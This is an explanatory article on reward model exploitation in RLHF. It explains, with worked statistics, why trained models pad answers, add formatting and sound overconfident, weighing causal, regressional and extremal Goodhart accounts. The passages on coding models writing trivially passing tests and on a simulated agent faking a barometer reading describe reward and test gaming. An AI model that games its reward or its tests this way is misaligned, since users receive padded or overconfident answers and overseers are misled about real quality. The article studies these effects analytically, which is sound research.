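# Length, formatting and confident tone in reward model exploitation: the causal Goodhart explanation

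## Reward models and the habits that training against them produces

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for a human reader's judgement. Developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to "help me plan my sister's wedding", but almost anybody can compare two answers and pick one. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust a language model until its answers score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, and is still a common stage in training chat models.

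Language models trained against a reward model often come to write longer answers, with more lists and bold text and a more confident tone. Their scores rise without a matching gain in quality. One of several competing explanations is causal Goodhart, which holds that these features accompany good answers in the data because something else, such as how much the writer knew, produces both. Training that changes the features alone would then break the link.

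### Preference data

Reward models are trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer somebody preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the usual way to collect these labels. An annotator reads two answers side by side and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties, but an early eight-point scale had none, so annotators had to choose. Developers commonly discard most of this detail and train only on "A" or "B".

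The label records which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not why, and both answers may be wrong. If one annotator picks answer A because it corrects a mistake in the question and another picks it because it looks thorough, they produce the same label.

The label does not have to come from an annotator. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, used three datasets whose labels were produced in different ways. WebGPT holds about 19,600 examples in which people compared long answers to open questions. Stack takes pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred. In RLCD, a language model writes both answers, one of them under an added instruction such as to be unhelpful, and the other is automatically labelled as preferred. Strong language models now also make many of the comparisons,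 though according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts life as an ordinary language model. Developers add a small layer at the end that outputs a single number for a whole answer, where the original network would have predicted the next word. To fit that number to the comparisons they use the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model from 1952 that turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

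$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores leaves it at 73%, and a score on its own has no meaning.

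Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable under the formula. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The correction is larger when the annotator chose B, and it raises B's score relative to A's.

A reward model is trained to predict choices between responses without being given the reasons for them, so any property of the text that helps predict those choices can influence the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and that collecting more comparisons does not settle which one is right. If the more informative answer in a dataset were always also the longer one, a score that tracks information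 and a score that tracks word count would rank every pair identically.

### Two ways of optimizing against the score

The policy is the language model that developers train or sample from. The proxy is the reward model's score, and true quality is what that score should track.

The simpler way of using the proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the policy, so it can only choose among answers the policy already tends to write. Suppose the policy writes answer A half the time and answer B the other half, and A scores higher. With four draws, the method returns B only if all four are B, so it returns A 15 times in 16. But an answer that the policy writes once in a million draws will almost never appear in sixteen draws, however high its score would be.

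In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The updated policy then generates the next batch. Without limits on this process, the policy can end up producing nonsensical output. Lambert mentions repeated text, switches of language and large numbers of special characters.

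Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. In words: take the answers that the new policy writes, ask of each one how many times more probable it is under the new policy than under the old, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows large when the new policy makes a habit of answers that the old one would hardly ever have written. Training then maximizes

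$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence},$$

where β sets how much the movement costs. Most RLHF implementations still include this penalty as of 2026, by Lambert's account.

The penalty slows the drift but does not stop it. As Lamparth and colleagues state, the policy that maximizes this objective gives each answer its probability under the starting model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.1, the one-point gap between A and B multiplies the odds in A's favour by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. A preference that split annotators 73 to 27 becomes a nearly exclusive preference for A. Published values of β can be even lower, such as the 0.04 in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues. The figure of 22,000 is only an illustration, because real runs need not reach this optimum and reward models differ in the scale of their scores.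 But it shows how a mild, consistent tilt in the scores can become a fixed habit of the policy.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimized against the proxies. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence grows only roughly with the logarithm of n, from 1.8 at n = 16 to 10 at n = 60,000. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the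 square of the number of steps. Adding the penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early.

That rise and fall is the standard picture of over-optimizing against a reward model. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, their experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so it can't measure any gap between labels and what people really want. If human annotators overrate long answers, for instance, a gold model trained on their choices may well do the same.

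### Longer, more formatted, more confident

Length, lists, bold text and confident wording are surface features, because a writer can often change them while barely changing the content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 study of biases in preference models, shows this by pairing short answers about exercise with altered versions of the same answers. The invented example below does the same with an answer about why bread turns firm in the refrigerator.

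| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Plain | Cold speeds up the recrystallization of starch, which is probably why refrigerated bread turns firm. Freezing it should keep it fresher. |
| Longer | Many people notice that bread kept in the refrigerator turns firm, and there is a reason for this. Bread contains starch, and cold speeds up the recrystallization of that starch. This is probably why refrigerated bread turns firm. If you would like your bread to stay fresher, freezing it instead should help. |
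| Formatted | **Why it happens:** 1) Cold speeds up the recrystallization of **starch**. 2) This is probably why refrigerated bread turns **firm**. **What to do:** 1) Freezing it should keep it **fresher**. |
| Confident | Cold speeds up the recrystallization of starch, which is exactly why refrigerated bread turns firm. Freezing it will definitely keep it fresher. |

The longer version uses 52 words to say what the plain one says in 21. The formatted version breaks the same sentences into pieces. The confident version changes the claim itself, because removing "probably" makes the answer assert more than it did before. Still, someone who wants to know what to do with the bread learns the same thing from all four.

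Lambert prints two Tülu 3 models' answers to the question of what RLHF is, one from before training on preferences and one from after. The first answer is four paragraphs of prose. The second gives similar information at greater length, in numbered lists with bold headings. The second model's developers had trained it directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, using a variant of the method that controls for length. One pair of answers proves little, but larger measurements support at least the increase in length. In the WebGPT experiment of Singhal and colleagues, for example, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

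The evidence that training against reward models produces confident wording is less consistent. Lambert says over-optimization typically produces verbose, confident-sounding answers. In training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, however, expressed confidence stayed at its starting level under the ordinary reward and rose only after they added a length penalty.

Researchers can measure length and formatting by counting, but measuring confidence requires a judgement about wording. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures length by the number of characters and bolding by the number of double asterisks, which mark bold text in Markdown. The tests in *BiasReducer* (September 2026) cover length, formatting and assertiveness, along with other features that may lead a reward model to score an answer too highly, such as flattery and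 appeals to authority.

### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A reward model's score is a measure that training turns into a target.

Goodhart's law does not explain why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types of failure. The basketball examples come from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that article.

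- Regressional Goodhart: selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for its noise, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimization reaches unusual cases where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, who needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart: raising the proxy directly fails to raise the goal, because their correlation was not causal in that direction, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow.
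- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent with aims of its own exploits the proxy, as when hopeful players lie about their height.

Good basketball players are taller than average. Someone who needs a tall person to reach a high shelf, and has only a list of names and playing records, is right to call the best player on the list. This uses the correlation without changing anyone's skill. A person who takes up basketball to grow taller has confused observing a feature with setting it. Practising free throws directly improves that skill but doesn't change the person's height.

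The same goes for answers. If well-informed writers tend to write more, an editor who picks the longest of several finished answers may often pick a good one. But telling the writer of the plain bread answer to double the word count produces the second row of the table. Best-of-n sampling resembles the editor's choice. Reinforcement learning can act like the instruction, since any weight change that lengthens answers will raise a score that depends on length, whether or not the answers contain more knowledge.

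It would be premature to conclude that causal Goodhart explains why these habits raise reward without raising quality. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart, and long answers look the same under either. Noise in the reward could also favour long answers, as could a training algorithm that lengthens answers regardless of the reward model. Perhaps annotators simply like long answers, as Lambert believes many users do, in which case part of the supposed failure is a disagreement about what quality means.

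## What causal Goodhart means

The term causal Goodhart comes from Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), which Manheim and Garrabrant expanded into an article a year later. In the post, the term covers cases where the goal causes the proxy and cases where a third factor causes both. Garrabrant's example is eating caviar to become rich.

As a test, the post says that causal Goodhart "goes away" when someone picks a case in which the proxy is already high instead of acting to raise it. A developer who compares several finished algorithms on some test inputs and keeps the best one avoids causal Goodhart, because choosing an algorithm doesn't change how well it performs.

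Garrabrant could not think of a good example of causal Goodhart from AI, and expected AI systems to avoid such errors easily. Five years later, Gao and colleagues gave answer length as an example, but they used the term in a different sense. Manheim and Garrabrant had already changed the definition once before that. Whether a padded answer counts as causal Goodhart therefore depends partly on the definition.

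### A common cause in numbers

Suppose that answers differ in how informative they are. Call this informativeness I, and measure it so that the average answer has I = 0 and the variance is 1. Length L and quality Q each equal I plus some noise of their own, also with variance 1:

$$L = I + e_L, \qquad Q = I + e_Q$$

All the noise is independent and normally distributed, and the units are arbitrary. Informative answers tend to be long and good, but length itself does not improve quality.

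The variance of length L is 2, with 1 from informativeness I and 1 from noise, which here is wordiness. The covariance of L and quality Q is 1, because they have only I in common. The best estimate of an answer's quality from its length is therefore L/2. If an editor selects answers with L = 2, their average quality will be 1, because on average half of their extra length comes from informativeness and half from wordiness.

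Padding every answer by 2 units of length doesn't change its informativeness, so its quality stays the same. But predicting quality as L/2 would still give an increase of 1.

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that keeps the two operations apart. A plain condition means observing a value, and "do" means setting it:

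$$E[Q \mid L = 2] = 1, \qquad E[Q \mid \text{do}(L = 2)] = 0$$

We cannot tell from the data alone that the second number is 0. Suppose that in another world length does improve quality: L has variance 2, and Q equals L/2 plus independent noise of variance 1.5. The variance of Q is again 2, and its covariance with L is again 1. With normal distributions, L and Q therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds, and the editor who selects answers with L = 2 gets an average quality of 1 in either. But padding every answer by 2 raises quality by 1 in the second world and has no effect on it in the first. To find out which world we are in, we have to change the length of answers, and it is not obvious that anyone can do that without changing something else.

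### Three kinds of intervention

Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart as a collapse in the relation between metric and goal caused by the actions of the "regulator", meaning whoever is pursuing the goal. They distinguish three cases.

- **Shared cause.** The regulator sets the thing that produces both the metric and the goal. Their example is a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two different tests then correlate less than before, because one of the things that made some students do well on both no longer varies as it did.
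- **Intermediary.** The goal affects the metric through some step in between, and the regulator sets that step. If good answers were long because they contained more examples, a rule that every answer must have exactly five examples would do this.
- **Metric manipulation.** The regulator sets the metric itself, as when a teacher changes students' grades.

Padding an answer is closest to metric manipulation, though the fit is imperfect because the metric in RLHF is the reward model's score, and length is only one of the things that affect it. The names can be misleading here, because the usual explanation of length involves a shared cause, informativeness, yet padding is not a shared-cause intervention. Raising informativeness would be one, and it would be welcome because quality would increase along with length. The only loss would be that length no longer helped anyone tell the answers apart.

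This definition differs from the blog post's in two ways. First, it does not require a mistake. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who builds windmills where the wind is strong. Enough windmills will slow the wind, even if the planner fully understood it beforehand.

The other difference concerns a regulator who overlooks a common cause but only selects. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this mistake can worsen regressional or extremal Goodhart but never amounts to causal Goodhart. Manheim repeats the point in a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), and reserves the term for actions that change the causal structure. A common cause in the data is therefore not enough for causal Goodhart unless someone also intervenes.

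An overlooked common cause can still spoil selection, for example in best-of-n sampling. Length predicts quality only when the answers being compared differ in informativeness, and sixteen draws from one policy, answering one prompt, may all rest on much the same knowledge. If the variance of I is 0.1 among these draws, compared with 1 among the many writers in the preference data, a draw 2 units longer than the others has an expected quality advantage of 2 × 0.1/1.1, or about 0.18. The rule learned from the preference data would predict an advantage of 1.

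The result here is nearly as disappointing as with padding, even though nobody has changed any answer. Garrabrant's test therefore needs a qualification, because sampling removes the problem only if the common cause varies among the samples about as much as it did in the original data. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selection with the common cause held fixed resembles extremal Goodhart, because the regime has changed.

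### Causal Goodhart as a generalization of noise

Gao and colleagues start from regressional Goodhart. In their simplest model, the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, then

$$E[\text{true} \mid \text{proxy}] = \text{proxy} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{true})}{\text{Var}(\text{true}) + \text{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If quality and noise have equal variances, an answer with a proxy score of 2 has an expected true score of 1. Optimizing the proxy raises quality and noise in proportion to their variances, so the expected true score grows more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

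They then describe causal Goodhart as a generalization of this. A feature may correlate with the true score even though, because of the causal structure, "selecting on the feature does not increase the gold score". Noise is a special case. It correlates with the proxy score because it is part of that score, but it has no causal connection with the true score. Their other case is length, which correlates with the true score because informativeness affects both.

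The remark about selecting, taken literally, is wrong for the example above, where selecting long answers raised average quality by 1. It is right if "selecting" includes training that pads the answers, or if the candidates hardly differ in informativeness. Only the padding is causal Goodhart under the earlier definitions. Gao and colleagues did not need to distinguish selecting from padding to explain the shape of some curves, where they expected causal Goodhart to look like regressional Goodhart.

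When an editor selects on length, the true score can be expected to rise more slowly than the proxy. The editor in the example gained half a unit of quality per unit of length, exactly what the noise formula gives with equal variances. Padding also produces this pattern if a training run gets part of its reward from padding and part from better content.

Neither mechanism makes the true score turn downward, at least in these simple models. But in the experiments it did turn downward. For best-of-n sampling, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the curve

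$$R = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient a describes the initial climb and b the bend. The score peaks at d = a/2b and falls afterwards. For reinforcement learning the bend is gentler, with b multiplied by log d in place of d.

They interpret the gap between a and the slope of the proxy score as the amount of regressional Goodhart, which by their account would include any causal Goodhart. They attribute the bend mostly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, causal Goodhart makes training improve the gold score less than the proxy score suggests, but the fall in the gold score comes mainly from extremal Goodhart.

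That is an interpretation of two fitted numbers. The researchers did not edit answers to test the effect of length, so the curves cannot show which features were responsible. Gao and colleagues also point out that the rule that the true score never falls might not hold if the noise had a different distribution.

### The two uses of answer length

In the same discussion, Gao and colleagues use length as an example of extremal Goodhart. Longer answers are always better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit, even though extra length stops helping somewhere beyond the data. They had seen this in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

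The extremal and causal accounts differ on when adding length fails to improve an answer. Suppose nearly all the answers in a dataset have between 50 and 300 words. On the simplest extremal account, going from 100 words to 200 improves an answer, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 does not. On the causal account, even padding a 100-word answer to 200 words does not improve it. One could therefore in principle tell the two accounts apart without looking at any very long answers.

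Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats every Goodhart failure as a mistaken belief about a causal diagram. The mistake can be about which arrows exist, the shape of the function along an arrow, or the randomness. Believing that length improves quality when there is no arrow from length to quality is an error of structure. Believing that the improvement continues forever, when it levels off at 300 words, is an error of function. Misjudging how noisy the score is would be an error about randomness. These categories don't match Manheim and Garrabrant's types exactly, but they fit the length examples well.

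The same ambiguity occurs with coding agents. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines causal Goodhart as the case where the proxy and the goal share a common cause that optimizing the proxy does not change. Its example is a language model that writes passing tests without the development work that usually goes with them. Its example of extremal Goodhart is a model that is told to maximize test coverage and writes tests that pass trivially and check no logic. Someone who saw only the finished tests might not be able to tell which category they belonged to.

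### Does training select or intervene?

With a KL penalty, the ideal policy only reweights the starting model's answers, by the factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats RLHF as a kind of selection. This gives a reason to doubt the assumption made so far that reinforcement learning can act on length directly.

In the worked example, such reweighting is harmless. With a reward of L/2 and β set to 0.5, the optimal policy's answers are longer by 2 on average and their average quality is higher by 1, which matches the editor's result. Long answers from the starting policy were often informative, so favouring them also makes the answers more informative on average. If training reached this optimum exactly, and the starting policy's answers to a prompt varied in informativeness as the preference data did, there would be no causal Goodhart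 in Garrabrant's sense.

Neither condition is likely to hold well. One policy's answers to the same prompt may differ little in what they convey. A small change to the weights might make every answer longer, but making every answer better informed could require knowledge the model doesn't have. Most of the reinforcement learning runs by Gao and colleagues had no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't predict where they would end up. Experiments that compare real training with selection are needed to find out how similar the two are.

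Selection alone can also do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that the spurious part can dominate as the penalty weakens. In a small example from the paper, RLHF lowers the rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training.

An invented case shows how this can happen. A starting policy writes good short answers 60% of the time, bad short answers 39% of the time and enormous, useless answers 1% of the time. The reward model gives them 1, 0 and 3. If one picks a good answer and a bad one at random, the reward model ranks them correctly 97.5% of the time. Applying the formula gives these results:

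| KL penalty β | Share of good answers |
|---|---|
| No optimization | 60% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 2% |

The share rises and then collapses, even though no answer has changed. Reweighting alone produces this effect, which is extremal Goodhart. A fall in quality after reinforcement learning is therefore poor evidence of causal Goodhart.

### The policy as a tool or as an agent

If the policy is the designer's tool, then the designer is padding the answers through training, and padding falls under causal Goodhart. But a policy in reinforcement learning also looks rather like an employee on a bonus scheme. Manheim and Garrabrant call what employees do the cobra effect, after the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

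In their "normal cobra effect", the regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise the metric, and the agent changes an additional cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked or assumed was constant. Length could be that cause. They class this as adversarial Goodhart but note that it is also causal Goodhart by metric manipulation. In a non-causal version, the agent responds to the incentive only by selecting, and the result is regressional or extremal Goodhart.

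Gao and colleagues set adversarial Goodhart aside because they thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. But the cobra effect requires only an incentive and a way to respond to it, such as breeding snakes. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of the original post, argues that the adversarial type is defined by agents while regressional and extremal Goodhart are defined by statistics, which makes it hard to show that the types are mutually exclusive. Padded answers illustrate this problem because they can be classed as adversarial or as another type, and the relationship between length and quality is the same either way.

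*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) shows learning algorithms falling into metric manipulation, or avoiding it, in a very simple experiment. A simulated dog wants to take its walk in sunshine. The weather depends on air pressure, which the dog can't see, but a barometer in the house reads it correctly 90% of the time. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to "high" without affecting the weather.

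Ashton trained two standard algorithms ten times each. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, learned to press the button and go out without a coat in all ten runs. A2C, which learns only from what its current policy is doing, waited for a genuine high reading in all ten. Its average reward was 4.15, against 2.05 for DQN. When Ashton made the pressure persist from one period to the next, DQN again learned to press the button every time. Ashton suggests that DQN likely learned this because its stored experience did not record earlier actions, so it mixed genuine high readings with forced ones.

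Common RLHF algorithms probably don't share A2C's immunity, even though they also learn from the current policy's own answers. A2C's reward depended on the real weather, and each useless button press reduced it. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, which is a proxy, like the barometer. If that model learned from old comparisons that longer answers tend to win, it will keep rewarding length no matter how little the padding is worth.

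Developers could check whether longer answers are still better by collecting new human comparisons of the policy's answers. The definition of causal Goodhart affects what we should expect from retraining the reward model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues estimated the effect of repeatedly retraining the reward model during a run. Their formula predicts less extremal failure but no reduction in regressional failure, in which they would include length. That estimate assumes the coefficients stay the same from round to round. If padding has broken the link between length and quality, and people notice, the new comparisons should teach the reward model to give length less weight. They would not provide a similar correction for ordinary random noise.

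### Right for prediction, wrong for optimization

A real reward model reads the whole answer, so it has more to go on than length. Add a content signal C to the example, equal to I plus independent noise of variance 1. This stands for the reward model's imperfect reading of what the answer conveys. The best prediction of informativeness, and so of quality, is now

$$\hat{I} = \tfrac{1}{3}C + \tfrac{1}{3}L$$

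Length and content get equal weight because they are equally noisy. The weights add up to less than 1 because the prediction also leans toward the average answer.

Adding length to this formula reduces the error variance of its prediction of I from 1/2, with content alone, to 1/3. A developer who tested the reward model on comparisons of ordinary answers would see it do worse without length and would have reason to keep it. But padding an answer by 2 raises the prediction by 2/3 without improving the answer.

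A better reader of content relies less on length. If the content noise has variance 0.1, the weights become 10/12 for content and 1/12 for length. In general, with content noise of variance s, the weight on length is

$$w_L = \frac{s}{1 + 2s}$$

The weight on length shrinks toward zero as the reading improves, but doesn't reach zero while any noise remains. With a weight of 1/12, padding by 2 gains only 1/6, but a policy that can pad by 8 without penalty gains 2/3 again.

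Fokoué ran a simulation of the same kind. A hidden variable drove both the content quality and the length of each answer. Human preference equalled twice the content quality plus noise, so length had no effect on it. The reward model's inputs were length and a noisy measure of content quality. Ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53, so padding an answer raised its reward by about 0.53 per unit of added length. In 100 repetitions, the weight never came near zero, the true causal effect of length.

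The figure of 0.53 depends on the chosen variances and doesn't estimate anything about real reward models. The simulation shows that a model can give weight to length without any mistake in the fitting, because the regression found the best linear predictor for its data. Fokoué also built a corrected model that gave length a weight of about zero, which was right because length had no effect in the simulation. With real preference data, someone would first have to establish that it has no effect.

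*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws a diagram of reward modelling in which some factors affect the true reward and others, such as length, do not. Arrows run from both groups to the predicted reward. This helps clarify the phrase "non-causal correlation". Lengthening an answer does cause a higher predicted reward, but in the causal Goodhart account it does not cause higher quality. The proposed remedy is a reward model whose prediction stays constant when only the irrelevant factors change. In the example, this means dropping length and accepting the error variance of 1/2. Length is still useful for predicting which existing answer is better, but it should not be used to reward a policy that can change length at will.

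### What each account predicts

In the pure causal account, a common cause links length and quality, and length has no effect of its own on quality. In the pure regressional account, the score is true quality plus errors not specifically related to length. In the pure extremal account, length does improve answers over the usual range, but the reward model extrapolates that improvement too far. Real reward models might suffer from all three problems.

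El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that noise does little damage when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, meaning that large errors are more common than large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that the errors are independent of the goal. When both were normally distributed and the goal varied more than the error, selection kept raising the goal without limit, even though the proxy became useless for ranking the remaining cases. They called this outcome benign. They also constructed an example with heavy-tailed errors that tended to be largest where the goal was small, and in that example selecting harder on the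 proxy drove the goal toward its minimum. The regressional account can therefore explain a fall in quality if the errors are distributed in this way.

The middle column of the table below best distinguishes the accounts. They agree under selection, and they can be hard to tell apart at extreme lengths.

| Account | Selecting longer answers from those already written | Lengthening answers directly, within the usual range | Extreme lengths |
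|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Quality rises, though less than length, if the answers differ in informativeness | Score rises and quality stays the same | Score keeps rising with padding; quality stays flat, or falls if length itself is a burden |
| Regressional | Quality rises if longer answers are better; selecting on score raises quality by less than the score | Score follows quality, apart from chance errors that differ between reward models | With normal errors, quality rises more slowly than the score; with heavy-tailed errors it may stall or fall |
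| Extremal | Quality rises within the usual range | Score and quality rise together | Score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls |

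## The argument in five premises, and what it means to change one feature of a text

The causal account makes several claims at once, and some could be right while others are wrong. For answer length, the argument goes like this:

1. In preference data, longer answers tend to win because something else, such as the writer's knowledge, makes answers both longer and better.
2. The reward model responds to length itself, so lengthening an answer raises its score.
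3. Lengthening an answer, with no other change, does not improve it.
4. Training lengthens the policy's answers without a matching increase in whatever normally makes good answers long.
5. These steps account for much of the reward that the policy gains without gaining quality.

One can make the same argument about lists, bold text or confident wording, and it may hold for one feature and fail for another. For example, expressed confidence did not rise when Lamparth and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward, so premise 4 fails for confidence in those runs, even if the reward model favoured confident answers.

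| Premise | What would refute it | What would then explain the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Common cause | Annotators pick the longer of two answers that convey the same things | People really do like length |
| 2. Reward model responds to length | Lengthening answers leaves their scores unchanged | The training algorithm lengthens answers by itself |
| 3. Length alone does not help | Lengthening ordinary answers improves them | Extremal Goodhart, if the benefit stops at unusual lengths |
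| 4. Training adds only length | The longer answers convey correspondingly more | Noise in the reward, if quality still lags behind the score |
| 5. Length accounts for much of the problem | A policy held to its original length gains just as much empty reward | Noise, or unusual answers of some other kind |

The common cause is not essential to the argument. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) point out in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that a correlation can also come from how the data were selected. For example, a developer might assume that annotators made a mistake whenever a much longer answer lost, and delete those pairs. Long answers would then win more often in the remaining data, even if length and quality were unrelated. The reward model could learn to favour length from this data, although padding an answer would not improve it.

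Finding that longer answers get higher scores doesn't establish premise 2. In the previous section's worked example, a reward model that used only the content signal C would score longer answers higher on average, because informative answers are longer, but padding an answer wouldn't raise its score. In a similar example from *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025), the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, so a reward model that ignores sentiment may still appear to penalize negative reviews.

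"Much of the reward" in premise 5 is vague, but one can put a number on it. Suppose that training raises the average score by 2 points, and careful comparisons of the answers show that better quality accounts for only 1.2 of them. The other 0.8 points come without a matching gain in quality. If padding adds 0.3 points per 100 words and the answers have grown by 130 words of padding, then padding explains 0.39 points, or about half of the 0.8. These figures are invented, but a real study would need to measure each of these quantities.

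### Four ways to add twelve words

Nobody can lengthen an answer "with no other change". Length is the number of words in a text, so making an answer longer means adding particular words.

Suppose a user asks how much paint to buy for a room, and the answer is "You will need about 4.5 litres for one coat." Each addition below lengthens this answer from 9 words to 21.

| Way of lengthening | Added sentence | What the reader gets |
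|---|---|---|
| Repetition | So for a single coat, 4.5 litres is about what you need. | Nothing new |
| Preamble | Working out the paint before you shop is a sensible first step. | Nothing new, and a later answer if it comes first |
| Worked step | The walls measure 45 square metres, and each litre covers about ten. | A way to check the answer |
| Relevant caveat | Bare plaster soaks up more, so buy extra if yours is new. | A different shopping list, for some readers |

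A program that counts words can't distinguish these four answers, but a reader could easily find the last two better than the original and the first two worse. So it makes little sense to ask whether twelve more words improve the answer.

An experimenter who asks a language model to "make this answer longer" lets the model choose what to add. Suppose preamble lowers quality by 0.1 and a worked step raises it by 0.5. If the model adds preamble 90% of the time and a worked step the other 10%, the average effect is −0.04. If it adds each half the time, the average effect is +0.20. Two experiments that differed only in these proportions would lead to opposite conclusions about whether length helps.

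More precise instructions reduce this problem, but they also change what the experiment measures. Reber and colleagues compare an instruction to make an answer "more helpful" with one that also asks for additional relevant information or clarification, and note that changing the instruction changes which attribute the rewrite modifies.

### Lists and hedges

Formatting looks easier to isolate, because one can put line breaks and bullet points into a paragraph and keep every word. But few people write lists that way. "Prime the wall first, unless the paint is self-priming, and then apply two coats" would more likely become:

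- Prime the wall
- Apply two coats

This version is easier to scan, but it leaves out the exception. Turning a paragraph into a list can also add a claim. If somebody numbers three reasons for choosing a paint, readers may assume the first is the most important, though the original paragraph didn't rank them. So an experiment that only inserts line breaks tests something different from one that rewrites the text as short fragments, even though researchers could describe either result as "the effect of lists".

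Confident wording is even harder, because deleting a hedge also changes the claim, as it did in the bread answer. Suppose readers take "4.5 litres is probably enough" to mean a 70% chance and "4.5 litres is enough" to mean certainty. We can score each statement by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the paint is enough and 0 if it isn't. A lower score is better.

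If the paint is enough in 70% of such cases, the hedged statement has an average error of

$$0.7 \times (1 - 0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.21,$$

and the unhedged one has an error of 0.30. Deleting "probably" makes the answer worse. But if the paint is enough in 95% of cases, the errors are 0.11 and 0.05, and the deletion is an improvement. The two versions break even at 85%. The effect of confident wording on quality thus depends on how often the claims are true, which an experimenter can't learn from the wording.

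Some edits, such as opening with "Here is the definitive guide", make the answer sound more confident without changing what it says about the paint. An experimenter who wants to test tone alone might prefer to add this opening, but it also makes the answer longer.

### Does water kill?

Epidemiologists have argued about a similar problem for years. In a 2016 article, *Does Water Kill?*, Miguel Hernán argued that a causal question is unclear until someone specifies what would change. Lundberg's slides on the article, *Versions of Treatment* (2019), go through the title question step by step, using the 1854 London cholera epidemic, in which John Snow traced the deaths to water. One has to specify that the water is fresh, that the person drinks a swig of it from the Broad Street pump between August 31 and September 10, and what the alternative is, such as getting all their water from other pumps.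 Hernán recommends adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

Body weight is closer to answer length. A person can reach a given weight by exercising or by smoking, and the risk of death will probably differ. VanderWeele (2018), in an eAppendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework*, proposes that setting a variable to some value is well defined for an outcome if it gives each individual a single value of that outcome, or a single distribution of values. By this standard, "set the paint answer to 21 words" is roughly well defined for reading time but not for quality, because the four 21-word answers differ in quality.

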